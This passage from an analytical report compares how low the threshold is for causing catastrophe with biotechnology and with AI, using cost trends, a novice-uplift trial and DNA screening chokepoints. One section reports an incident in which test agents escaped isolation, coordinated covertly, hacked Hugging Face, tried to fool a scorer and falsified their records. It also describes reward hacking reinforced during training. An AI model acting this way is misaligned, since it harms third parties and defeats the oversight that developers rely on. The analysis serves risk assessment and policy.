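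In *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*, Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris (2014) accept that people can order DNA easily but dispute that ordering it is most of the work. The teams that synthesised poliovirus and reconstructed the 1918 influenza virus relied on specialist expertise, experience and equipment. These were available in academic laboratories, but an amateur working at home would struggle to get them.

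Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studied former weapons programmes, takes the objection further in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014). She argues that the necessary skill often belongs to a team rather than to any one member, and depends on how the team is managed. Secrecy harms it, because people who aren't allowed to talk to each other can't correct each other's mistakes. When the Soviet Union moved anthrax production to a new plant in Kazakhstan, the staff took several years to get the process working, even with written procedures and help from experienced colleagues. If she is right, a group can't match the ability of a good laboratory just by hiring a few good scientists.

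But her cases are mostly from the twentieth century, and producing a weapon on a large scale is a different task from making a small amount of a virus that spreads by itself. In *What Rough Beast?* (2009), Gautam Mukunda, Kenneth Oye and Scott Mohr regard tacit knowledge as one of the most important barriers to making biological weapons. They also observe that a central aim of synthetic biology is to remove the need for it by developing standard parts that behave predictably, and that this effort is well funded.

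The disagreement is therefore mostly about timing. Even Chyba did not think biology was open to amateurs in 2006. Mukunda, Oye and Mohr expect the barrier to weaken, while Ouagrham-Gormley doubts that new tools can remove the part of it that depends on teamwork. A price curve cannot settle this, but past attempts to do the work can help.

### Aum Shinrikyo and the horsepox virus

The wealthy cult Aum Shinrikyo failed to spread anthrax in Tokyo, but in 1995 its members murdered more than a dozen people on the city's underground with the nerve agent sarin. According to Chyba and Greninger, the anthrax attack failed because the cult had acquired a generally harmless vaccine strain and never mastered spreading the bacteria through the air.

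This case supports the view that skill is the barrier, because money and some training were not enough even for a group that could run a chemical weapons programme. Ouagrham-Gormley adds that the cult's structure made things worse, which is plausible for an organisation that prized loyalty and secrecy.

But a better-informed colleague could have caught the use of the wrong strain, so that mistake shows only a lack of expertise, which a group might find elsewhere. Only the failed dispersal is good evidence that practical skill is a barrier, and dispersal matters much less for a disease that passes from person to person. The case is also more than thirty years old, and it shows that one group fell short but not by how much.

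Al Qaeda is weaker evidence for either side. Chyba reports that its search for biological weapons used one microbiologist with a doctorate and perhaps several people with first degrees. The programme seems to have been more aspirational than effective when American forces drove the group out of Afghanistan in 2001. It may have failed for lack of skill or for lack of time.

The strongest recent evidence that the threshold has fallen comes from the University of Alberta. In 2018 the virologists Ryan Noyce and David Evans, with Seth Lederman of a company that wanted a vaccine, reported that they had made the horsepox virus from synthetic DNA. The work took a few people in a university laboratory about half a year and cost about $100,000. In 2004 Chyba and Greninger had called smallpox, with a genome 25 times as long as poliovirus's, a fundamentally greater challenge to synthesise. Horsepox is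 not known to cause serious disease in people, but it belongs to the same family as smallpox and has a genome of similar size.

A World Health Organization committee recorded that the work had not required exceptional skill, much money or much time. That judgement may understate the skill involved, because Evans had studied this family of viruses for decades, and people easily overlook tacit knowledge they already have.

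So the horsepox work shows that a small group without a state's resources can make a large virus if the group includes experts. It does not show that anyone else can. Aum Shinrikyo is not a counterexample, because nobody in the cult had comparable experience. Neither case shows what people with skills between these two levels, from students to ordinary working biologists, could do.

### A trial with 153 beginners

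A trial in 2025 tested the bottom of that range. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) examined whether large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, help beginners do practical laboratory work. They supplied the laboratory and tested participants' hands-on work, whereas the physicists in Livermore's Nth Country Experiment worked on paper and could assume access to a weapons industry.

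The study recruited 153 people around Boston, most of them undergraduates, none with more than two weeks' practice in the main techniques. Researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to work on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one used in gene therapy. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions or teacher, and they had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

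Three of the tasks (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus) formed the core sequence. Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed all three, compared with five people without it (6.6 per cent).

A difference of one person is very weak evidence of an effect. Hong and colleagues' 95 per cent interval ranges from a success rate with AI that is a quarter of the rate without it to one that is 2.6 times as high. They had planned the trial expecting 19 per cent to succeed without AI and 40 per cent with it, while a panel of specialists and expert forecasters had predicted 12 and 27 per cent. The work proved much harder for beginners than either group expected. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

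The researchers also pooled the five tasks in a statistical model. They did this after the fact, so the result deserves less weight than the planned comparison. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86 per cent probability that the effect is positive.

The model's direct estimate is that AI multiplies the chance of finishing the core sequence by only 1.3. Multiplying 1.4 by itself for each step would overstate the benefit, implying that AI nearly triples the chance of finishing three steps. The benefit varied from task to task, and AI may help a lot at one step but not at the next. In growing cells, 69 per cent succeeded with AI and 55 per cent without, and the AI group finished about six days sooner. In assembling DNA, the AI models often produced wrong sequences and recommended wrong materials,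 and the AI group did no better in the end.

The AI group got further overall, leading at 21 of the 22 stages that Hong and colleagues tracked. The models seem to have been good at getting people started. But both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, and the AI users trusted their assistants less as the weeks went by. Hong and colleagues suggest that some laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching someone than by reading. That is what one would expect if tacit knowledge were the obstacle.

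A beginner starting from nothing lacks equipment, materials and skill. Participants in the trial by Hong and colleagues did not have to find equipment or materials, but 94 per cent still failed to complete the core sequence. A lack of skill alone was therefore enough to stop most of them, at least for eight weeks.

The other 6 per cent, five people with almost no experience, completed the sequence in about 150 hours with only the internet to guide them, and more would presumably have done so with more time. More than half of the group without AI managed to grow cells, which had been a standard example of a technique that one must learn from a mentor. The trial does not refute the sceptics' general claim, but a lack of tacit knowledge seems to be a much smaller obstacle at some steps than at others.

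The real threshold is higher than these results suggest, because participants didn't have to buy anything, build a laboratory or hide what they were doing. They also did the tasks separately, without joining them into one project, and the DNA task was simpler than its real counterpart. On the other hand, AI might help more than it did here. The participants had four hours of training in using the models, and 40 per cent of the AI group never showed a model a picture of their work. But heavier users did no better at growing cells, so more use might not have helped. The developers' safety filters were off, so the trial measured what the models could do, not what the public versions would allow.

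Two of the funders, including an association of AI companies, each had a representative on the advisory board. Hong and colleagues say that the funders had no authority over the design, and the planned outcome and analysis were on public record before anyone saw which group had done better.

The models are the most dated part of the study. Participants had access to GPT-5 only for the last 16 days, and developers have released many stronger models since. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. It suggests only that mid-2025 models probably did not make such beginners more than about 2.6 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, and it does not measure the effect on trained biologists.

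A one-off gain of that size would not change the long-run risk much. If the number of capable actors doubles every two years, multiplying it by 1.4 means it reaches any given level about one year sooner, and multiplying it by 2.6 means less than three years sooner. Repeated gains would matter more because they would shorten the doubling time. Nobody can calculate the rate of such gains from one trial. A second trial with the same tasks and newer models would give a first estimate, but the results of the 2025 trial appeared six months after it ended, and AI developers release new models more often than that.

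### Stronger models and design tools

Results from written tests are more alarming than those from the laboratory. Hong and colleagues report that leading models now outperform experts on tests of biological knowledge, planning and troubleshooting, citing 2026 reports from OpenAI and Anthropic among their examples. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 in 2025, people who used it to write plans for acquiring a biological weapon scored about 2.5 times as high as people with only the internet. Amodei wrote in his January 2026 essay that, by Anthropic's measurements, models in mid-2025 might already have been doubling or tripling the chance of success in several relevant areas.

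Doubling is within the range that Hong and colleagues found, and tripling is slightly outside it. The figures may not conflict, because a person can have an excellent plan and still fail to carry it out. Anthropic tightened the safeguards on Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training to make such weapons. This precaution should not count as evidence that the model could provide that help.

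The gap between the tests and the trial may also depend on who is asking the questions. Beginners often can't phrase questions in technical language, as the experts who write the tests do, or recognise a wrong answer. If this explanation is right, AI should help people with some training more than complete novices. Amodei similarly thinks models are approaching the point where, without safeguards, they could take someone with a degree in science or engineering, but not biology, through the whole process. The trial doesn't support the prediction that training increases the benefit from AI, since earlier experience of biology made no detectable difference to how much AI helped with growing cells, although no participant had very much experience.

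Design tools are a separate development and help a different group. Biologists train these models on genetic sequences or protein structures instead of ordinary text. In September 2025, Samuel King, Brian Hie and colleagues at Stanford University and the Arc Institute reported that such models had generated complete genomes for viruses that infect only bacteria. The team tested about 300 designs, and 16 worked. It had excluded viruses that infect people, animals or plants from the training data.

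This remarkable result is an example of the performance effect, not the access effect. About one design in 20 worked, and it took an expert laboratory to identify them. The tool helped a skilled team achieve more, but it didn't help anyone who couldn't do the laboratory work.

Automating that work would be a bigger change for beginners. Hong and colleagues say their results do not cover models connected to tools that automate laboratory procedures. If a machine grew the cells and assembled the DNA, beginners would no longer have to do the work that stopped 94 per cent of the study's participants, and Chyba's prediction would come true in a stronger form than he imagined.

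### Who meets which requirement

The evidence supports a rough verdict on one harm, which is making a known contagious virus in a laboratory and releasing it. The entries below are judgements rather than measurements. "Trained individuals" are working biologists acting alone, and "expert teams" are small groups with years of experience with similar viruses.

| Requirement | Amateurs | Trained individuals | Expert teams | States |
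|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Within reach for some | Within reach | Met | Met |
| Material | Hard to obtain | Partly available at work | Available through normal research | Met |
| Equipment | Mostly missing | Available at work | Met | Met |
| Written knowledge | Improving with AI | Met | Met | Met |
| Tacit knowledge | Missing for most | Uncertain | Met | Met, sometimes after years |
| Organisation | No team to correct mistakes | No team to correct mistakes | Met, if every member agrees | Met |
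| Delivery | Low for a contagious agent | Low for a contagious agent | Low for a contagious agent | Met |
| Concealment | Suspicious purchases | Colleagues may notice | Any member may talk | Possible for decades |
| Time | Unknown | Unknown | Months | Years for a full programme |

When someone else provides the laboratory, tacit knowledge is the main constraint on amateurs. Outside a trial, they would also need to obtain equipment and materials, so the share who could do the whole job must be well below 6 per cent. AI has most improved their access to written knowledge, which was already fairly good.

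Expert teams can make a known virus. The Alberta group is the clearest case, and because it was small and lacked a state's resources, synthetic biology already counts as low-threshold for this task. The obstacle for such teams is human rather than technical, since every member would have to be willing or deceived, and all would have to keep quiet.

States can go further. Chyba and Greninger describe a Soviet programme that employed tens of thousands of people in violation of the Biological Weapons Convention and, by several accounts, turned smallpox into a weapon. The programme stayed largely hidden until the end of the Cold War, whereas an industry producing bomb material would have been much harder to hide. The open question is whether governments want such weapons. Cross and Carus (2025), in *The Biological Weapons Paradox*, treat new technology as only one influence on that decision,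 alongside military usefulness and bureaucratic politics.

The evidence is weakest for trained individuals, who matter most for an estimate of risk. Most of the 180,000 authors in Sotos's count probably belong to this group. If nearly all of them could make a dangerous virus alone, the number of people to worry about is already large, but if the work needs a team, that number is far smaller and team members can watch each other. No published trial has tested people like these, with or without AI. They would be harder to recruit than undergraduates, and if many of them succeeded, the trial might be too dangerous to publish in full.

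Being able to make a virus also doesn't mean being able to cause a catastrophe. In 2005 researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and three other institutions recreated the 1918 influenza virus to find out why it had been so deadly. Chyba and Greninger estimate that the 1918 pandemic killed at least 20 to 40 million people, roughly 1 or 2 per cent of the world's population at the time. Bostrom's threshold for catastrophe is 15 per cent, which is 1.2 billion people today. A virus that killed the same share of people now as the 1918 virus did then would kill between 80 and 180 million, far below that threshold.

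To reach that line, an actor would need a pathogen much worse than the one behind the deadliest pandemic of the past century, or several pathogens at once, that could spread despite vaccines and quarantine. No published experiment shows that a small group could do this. If a small group ever does, it will probably be an expert team with better design tools rather than a beginner with a chatbot. The number of people who can make a known virus is therefore a poor estimate of the number who could reach that line, and probably much too high.

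## Testing AI against both criteria

AI improves quickly by almost any measure, so it easily counts as exponential. Whether it is low-threshold depends on whether a group is training a frontier model, matching an older one, or running a model someone else trained.

### Training at the frontier

The usual measure of a training run is the number of arithmetic operations the computers perform. For frontier language models, that number has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to *Trends in AI*, a set of estimates that the research organisation Epoch AI updated in November 2026. The largest run Epoch AI knows of, which produced xAI's Grok 4 (released in July 2025), took about 5 × 10^26 operations, about 24 times as many as GPT-4. If growth has continued at the same rate, the largest runs are now nearly ten times bigger than that, but developers rarely publish these figures and outsiders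 can't check.

The long-term growth rate is more certain than the recent one. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) reports growth of 4.5-fold a year since 2010, but the 90 per cent range it quotes for 2022 to 2024 alone is 1.5-fold to 11.8-fold.

Training costs grow more slowly than computation because chips improve. Since 2023, the performance per dollar of AI chips has risen about 49 per cent a year. With computation growing fivefold a year, costs should therefore rise about 3.4-fold (5 ÷ 1.49), close to the 3.5-fold that Epoch AI reports. If GPT-4 cost $100 million in 2023 and costs grew 3.5-fold a year, a frontier model would cost about $4.3 billion in 2026.

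A developer also needs a large data centre. The largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has computing capacity equal to 1.5 million H100s, the Nvidia chip behind the 2023 AI boom. The biggest sites draw nearly a gigawatt, enough for roughly a million American homes, and take about two years to build. No small group can meet these requirements, and each year such a group would fall further short.

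More organisations may have the hardware to train frontier AI models than currently do so. Epoch AI thinks that most of the world's AI computing capacity probably lies outside the top laboratories. A count of the organisations that train frontier models understates the number that could, just as a count of nuclear-armed states leaves out the ten or so that could build a bomb but haven't. However, hardware isn't enough without experienced engineers.

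### Catching up with an older model

Matching an existing model gets cheaper every year. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the computation needed for a given performance falls roughly threefold a year. Combined with improvements in chips, this cuts the cost about 4.5-fold a year, or by half every five and a half months.

Other evidence gives somewhat different rates. Pilz and colleagues give figures for image classifiers that imply a halving every six and a half months. They also report that GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and that two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price, which is a halving every seven months. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite an informal estimate from Anthropic that improvements made after the main training run are worth another threefold a year. Including these gains shortens the halving time to just over three months.

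Part of this disagreement is about which computation to count. Many of the later improvements reduce the computation needed to train a model to a given level of performance, but they do so by having the model compute more for each answer. An analyst who counts only training will therefore overstate the saving.

If the cost of training falls 4.5-fold a year, a model as good as GPT-4 would cost about $1.1 million to train in 2026. Actual models suggest that the fall has been large. Moonshot, a Chinese company, released Kimi K2.5 in January 2026. Epoch AI estimates that training it took little more than a quarter of the computation used for GPT-4. Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one score, compared with 126 for the original GPT-4. Better algorithms may not explain the whole difference, because a newcomer can also avoid some of the leaders'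 work by training on the output of stronger models.

### Running a trained model

Most people who want an AI model's help will never train one, and running a model takes far less computation than training it. Training Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3-235B took about 4.8 × 10^24 operations. The model uses 22 billion of its parameters at a time, and producing each token (a word or part of one) takes roughly two operations per active parameter. A job of 100 million tokens, the limit AISI sets for one attempt at its simulated network attacks, therefore needs about 4.4 × 10^18 operations, around a millionth of the training total.

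Prices are correspondingly low. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* lists subscriptions to GLM-5.2, a leading open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, at $12.60 to $112 a month. Anyone can also download the model's parameters for free. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match frontier models within a year. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that a later version, GLM-5.3, had produced working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser for roughly $1,000 each.

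It is harder to say how fast the price of using a fixed capability is falling. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two pairs of models, each a closed model and an open one of similar skill, on tasks that both models solved every time. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 a task, and GLM-5.2, released four months later, cost $6.12. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, and DeepSeek V4-Pro, released five months later, cost $0.28. These figures imply that the price halves every three months for the first pair and in less than one month for the second.

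Neither comparison establishes a trend, and both use advertised prices from companies with different profit margins. DeepSeek V4-Pro was also weaker on the long simulated attacks, where it did worse than a cheaper Anthropic model released seven months earlier. The comparisons do show that an open copy can cost far less to use than the closed model it matches.

| Activity | Approximate cost in 2026 | Change |
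|---|---|---|
| Training a frontier model | $4 billion, by extrapolation | Rising 3.5-fold a year |
| Training a model as good as GPT-4 | $1 million, by extrapolation | Falling about 4.5-fold a year |
| One 100-million-token job on an open-weight model | $1 to $46 | Falling, at an uncertain rate |
| A month's subscription to an open-weight model | From $12.60 | No reliable trend |

By these figures, training frontier models is a high-threshold activity and using them is a low-threshold one. But the definition of a low-threshold technology also requires that the user could cause the stated harm. Almost everyone can afford a subscription to a model, though a subscriber could cause a catastrophe only if the model supplied whatever else they lacked.

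### How far open-weight models lag

The developer of a closed model can refuse requests, watch for misuse and ban users. AISI notes that a developer permanently loses these options once it publishes the model's parameters. The lag between the best closed models and the best open ones is therefore the time other people have to prepare for a new capability to become available without these controls.

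In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that open models had lagged behind closed ones by an average of four months since January. For each day, its researchers took the best open model available and found the last date on which no closed model was significantly better. They counted an open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5 per cent of recalculations on resampled test data. This test is generous, and noisier data would make the lag look shorter. When they required the open model's actual score to be higher, the lag rose to six months.

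The scores support the longer figure. The open models trailed by an average of eight ECI points, with a 90 per cent range of 7 to 11. The frontier has been advancing by about 14 points a year, so eight points is about seven months of progress. OpenAI took eight and a half months to make the same gain, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. Epoch AI adds that its method may understate the gap, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and the leading companies don't release everything they have.

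AISI measured open models' lag in cyber skills at four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten through most of 2025. In October, Epoch AI estimated it at six to seven months. Over a similar period, Epoch AI's estimate of the general lag rose from three months to four, so there is no clear evidence that open models are catching up or falling behind overall.

A lag of a few months can also mean a large difference in ability. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" on cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models. This is consistent with AISI's figure, because two closed models made very large jumps in April 2026. AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether open models will make similar jumps. Four to seven months is a reasonable range for planning. It is safer to assume four months when deciding how soon to be ready,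 and seven when describing the past.

### AI as a tool and as an accelerator

AI can contribute to a catastrophe as a tool, as an accelerator of research or as an actor.

As a tool, AI lowers the threshold of another technology for a person who already means harm. The evidence from biology and computing concerns this role. An analyst can use the existing model and treat AI as raising the number of capable people or their chance of success. The other technology's remaining requirements still apply, as with the beginners who couldn't complete the laboratory work even with AI's help. Wide access also doesn't produce harm immediately. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that polls in June and September 2026 found no detectable rise in the share of American adults who had experienced a cyber incident, though three months is a short time and such polls would miss a rare, very large attack.

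AI speeds up science in general, including work by people who mean no harm. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that this could fit a century of technological progress into a decade. They say human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year, while the total cognitive work AI can do grows more than 500 times faster, which implies roughly 25-fold a year. If AI now does 1 per cent as much research as people do, at that rate it would match them in about 17 months. Its contribution would look minor for most of that time, but from then on it would determine how fast total research effort grew.

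The weak step in the argument is from computation to research. MacAskill and Moorhouse derive AI's growth largely from trends in computing power and efficiency, but more computation doesn't produce proportionally more discoveries if scientists are waiting for experiments. They accept this for fields such as particle physics and drug development, and expect the largest gains in mathematics, computer science and other fields that depend on reasoning or simulation. Early evidence is consistent with this. Epoch AI found that the share of mathematics preprints acknowledging AI rose from 4 per cent in April 2026 to 25 per cent in August, and 6 per cent credited it with a substantial contribution. But these figures measure use, and a field can use AI widely without advancing any faster.

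If the argument is right, all the doubling times in the risk model would shrink. In the earlier example, 100 capable actors each have one chance in 100,000 a year of causing a catastrophe. If their number doubles every two years, the median time to a catastrophe is 16 years. If technology moved ten times faster and the number doubled every ten weeks, the median would be just over two years. The median shrinks sevenfold instead of tenfold because each actor wouldn't make attempts any more often.

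Defences might accelerate too, but perhaps not by as much. Vaccines, for example, need trials in people, which AI can't hurry much. In the earlier example, the number of capable actors doubled every two years, and defences that on their own would have halved it every four years stretched the doubling time to four years. If the attackers' technology advanced ten times faster and the defences didn't, the defences would stretch the doubling time only from 10.4 weeks to 11. The imbalance may be smaller than this, because an attacker working in biology would also have to wait for cells to grow.

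Institutions are the slowest to adapt. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare a tenfold acceleration in technical progress to a century of ordinary progress in which everyone was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. At that pace, a decade like the one governments spent on the failed protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention would bring as much technical change as a century does now.

### AI as an actor

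In both of those roles, a person chooses to cause harm. Grey and Segerie (2025) call this misuse in *The AI Risk Spectrum*. They distinguish it from misalignment, in which an AI system pursues something its developers didn't intend, even though the developers meant well. They warn that real cases often mix the two.

Misalignment doesn't fit a model that multiplies the number of capable actors by the chance that each one tries and succeeds. No person has to intend harm, so deterring or vetting people does little to prevent it. As the threshold for a technology falls, the best-equipped organisations gain the capability first and the dangerous minority gain it later, but a misaligned model could cause harm inside the leading company as soon as it is able to.

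A better starting point is the number of tasks that AI agents attempt. (An agent is a model that carries out a series of actions on its own.) If agents attempt N tasks a year, each has a chance q of going harmfully outside its instructions, and safeguards miss a fraction s of those cases, then

expected incidents per year = N × q × s.

With invented values of a billion tasks a year, a one-in-a-million chance per task and a 1 per cent miss rate, there would be ten incidents a year. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to late 2026. If use grew at the same rate and neither the chance per task nor the miss rate fell, there would be 46 incidents a year.

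Copies of an AI model share the same motives, unlike people, so the model's developer can lower q for every copy it hosts by retraining the model. No government can do this to a population. But the copies also share any flaws, so failures are likely to come in clusters. N × q × s gives the average number of failures, but not how bad a cluster could be.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models' hacking skills on computers that it had tried to isolate from the internet. The models reached the internet, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share AI models and data, and took over part of OpenAI's research network. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of this to an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The model was about the size of GPT-5.6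 Sol and running with reduced safeguards.

Two outside organisations investigated the agents' behaviour: METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises. In a summary under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had placed in separate environments, exchanged messages on a board they had set up themselves. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

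The agents were trying to pass the test, which had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 were 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed. Within four hours, the agents had a general way to get answers without doing the work. They then read a published description of the test and wrongly concluded that the scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating. Their most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check for cheating, so the intrusion couldn't have improved their scores.

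The damage was limited. The agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained some private data, and entered an application belonging to a customer of Modal, another cloud company. OpenAI says its own customers' data was unaffected.

There were warning signs before the attack. OpenAI traced the first message between agents to 12 May, 68 days before the 19 July alert that led it to uncover the activity. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that OpenAI missed or didn't act on. In late May, one of its teams saw agents leaving messages and reaching the internet, but the people who led the response to a related failure in early July didn't understand what that meant. They made repairs and restarted the tests, and by 8 July the agents had a new message board.

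Fortune (2026) noted in July that OpenAI had said the models acted without malice, and the outside investigators later found little that contradicts this. The agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, but they worked hard to deceive the scorer. More than 7 per cent of the records contained trial attempts to falsify what an agent had done. Some of the recorded reasoning shows agents recognising the problem, including one that called the attack "arguably unauthorized" and then returned to its goal.

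The evidence is stronger on behaviour than on safeguards. Greenblatt and his colleagues took no payment and read the records of about 1,300 agents. However, OpenAI supplied the records, nearly all of them came from a single week, and the terms of the review excluded any judgement of OpenAI's security. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* claims that the protections on its public products would have flagged the activity as unsafe. That may be true, but so far the only evidence for it is OpenAI's own statement.

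OpenAI had asked these agents to hack, so their attack on the wrong target is less surprising than hacking by an agent given an unrelated task. But OpenAI also found similar behaviour in ordinary programming work. In one case, an agent that was supposed to recreate a piece of software broke into its testing system, copied the original and received a high reward. Such attempts grew more frequent during a training run that contributed to the main model, and the training then reinforced them. The tendency came at least partly from the way OpenAI rewarded its models, and other developers use similar methods.

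An analyst who counts the people both able and willing to carry out this attack would find none and expect zero attacks, because OpenAI's staff were able to attack Hugging Face but had no wish to. Each recruit to a human conspiracy is another person who might reveal it, but hundreds of agents joined this attack and none alerted OpenAI. However, the agents wrote out much of their reasoning in readable text, which human conspirators seldom do, and OpenAI has since put far more computing power into monitoring that reasoning.

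The case shows that a serious attack no longer needs a person who wants one, but it doesn't show that AI agents could cause a catastrophe. OpenAI expects other models, including open ones, to reach comparable abilities soon. With a lag of four to seven months, that would be between November 2026 and February 2027. A developer who found the same fault in an open-weight model couldn't correct the copies that people had already downloaded.

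### AI and nuclear weapons compared

People who liken AI to nuclear weapons are usually thinking of the consequences. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) compares them on the standard grounds that both are dual-use and that a failure with either could be irreversible and affect the whole world. The main difference, it notes, is that AI has far lower barriers to entry and spreads much faster, so arms-control treaties may be too slow for it.

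The comparison comes out differently for training a model and for the model that results.

| | Nuclear weapons | Training a frontier model | A trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce inputs | Plutonium or highly enriched uranium | Advanced chips, electricity, capital | Few, if the parameters are public |
| Copying | Every bomb needs its own material | Every run needs its own computing time | Exact copies at almost no cost |
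| Speed of spread | From four states to nine in 63 years | Still a few companies | Open equivalents within months |
| Civilian benefit | Power and medicine, without the weapon | Large | Large, from the same model |
| Verification | Inspectors can measure the material | Sites are visible, but their use is not | No reliable way to find every copy |
| Control | Nine governments | A few companies and the states that host them | The developer, until release or theft |

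The case for comparing AI to nuclear weapons rests on training. Like an enrichment plant, a frontier data centre costs billions, takes years to build and is hard to hide. Few exist, and they depend on equipment that few firms can make. If the most capable models pose the worst dangers, monitoring a few sites would cover most of the risk as long as those models stay there. Rival governments also share an interest, as the nuclear powers did, in preventing an accident that could affect them all.

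The amount of uranium needed for a bomb changes little because physics sets it, so the IAEA can look for roughly the same quantity every year. But the computation needed for a given AI capability falls about threefold a year, or about 240-fold in five years. A limit on the size of training runs that covers a dangerous capability today would soon miss it unless governments kept lowering the limit, and each reduction would cover more companies with harmless purposes.

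Nuclear inspectors can check for theft by looking for missing material, but a thief who copies an AI model leaves the original in place. Chips are physical objects, but they are also ordinary goods that companies buy in the millions. Epoch AI found trade data consistent with the smuggling of more than $3 billion worth of chips into China through Malaysia. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

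It is harder to restrict AI than nuclear weapons without losing civilian uses. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a country can run reactors without having a bomb, and inspectors can tell civilian activity from weapons work reasonably well. An AI model that finds software flaws for a bank can also find them for a thief, so withholding it from the thief means withholding it from the bank too, unless the developer controls who uses it and for what.

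The analogy can also mislead about the danger itself. The bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945 showed what nuclear weapons do, whereas the catastrophic potential of AI is still an inference from trends, tests and incidents like the one at Hugging Face. Yet the comparison may understate the danger of AI. Nuclear accidents are possible, but nuclear weapons don't try to escape control, and strategists never had to plan for weapons that pursued aims of their own.

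Makrehchi takes some reassurance from history because societies eventually adapted to every earlier upheaval, including nuclear weapons. But one of his examples is the Black Death, which killed a third of Europe's population by Grey and Segerie's figure, so eventual adaptation is a poor standard of safety. Institutions also had decades to adapt to the printing press, whereas open-weight models make a new capability generally available a few months after it first appears. Any control modelled on nuclear safeguards therefore has to work before the parameters leave the developer's computers.

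## Choosing where to place controls

Governments would struggle to control biotechnology the way they control nuclear weapons because, as Chyba argued in 2006, treaties take too long to negotiate and there are too many small laboratories to inspect. Both problems also apply to AI.

### Treaties and inspections

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. In the 1990s, states failed to agree on a protocol for verifying compliance, though negotiators got as far as a chairman's draft of the final text. Over the same decade, DNA synthesis became hundreds of times faster.

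Chyba cautions that the protocol was never meant to deal with the new biotechnology, and he uses it only to show how slowly states make rules, so it is poor evidence on whether inspections would have worked. He thinks inspections could still be useful against large production plants, though they would probably fail against genetic engineering in small laboratories.

International rules already leave much of their implementation to national governments. The Biological Weapons Convention obliges its members to prohibit biological weapons on their own territory, and UN Security Council Resolution 1540 requires every UN member to control weapons materials and their export. A national law needs only one government's consent, so it should be quicker to pass than a treaty, although work on DNA screening has taken more than twenty years so far.

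Chyba (2020), in *New Technologies & Strategic Stability*, distinguishes weapon systems, such as hypersonic missiles, from enabling technologies, such as AI and biotechnology, which are not weapons but have many military uses. Arms control that depends on verification is hard to apply to enabling technologies. In biotechnology, costs are falling so fast and commercial incentives are so strong that he considers formal arms control "fanciful".

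A government therefore needs to control something narrower than a whole technology. It can look for a chokepoint, estimate how long the chokepoint will last, work out which actors a control there would stop, and prepare defences for when the control fails.

### Finding a chokepoint

A chokepoint is a material or service that most users need and few suppliers provide. For nuclear weapons, it is fissile material. For biology, *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026) concludes that synthetic DNA is the best place for a control, after a search through more than 200 possible control points, from pipettes to safety cabinets. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, published the report, and its writers work at Sentinel Bio, which funds projects in DNA security.

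Their main reason for focusing on synthetic DNA is that nearly every way of engineering a pandemic pathogen requires it. If a government restricted a more specialised input, such as a particular laboratory animal, an attacker could switch to a pathogen that didn't need it. Unlike an order for pipettes, a DNA order can also indicate the buyer's purpose, because the sequence may match a dangerous virus. Finally, only about 200 companies make gene-length DNA, and most are in a few places: 33 per cent in China, 25 per cent in the United States and 11 per cent in the EU.

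Sentinel Bio has an interest in this conclusion, but the reasoning is sound. As an exception, the report acknowledges that someone who already has a live pathogen doesn't need to build one, so the collections that store pathogens are a comparably important chokepoint.

### Who checks what

In *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack describes screening from his experience of running a DNA company. Software compares the ordered sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, the company investigates the customer, the customer's institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA.

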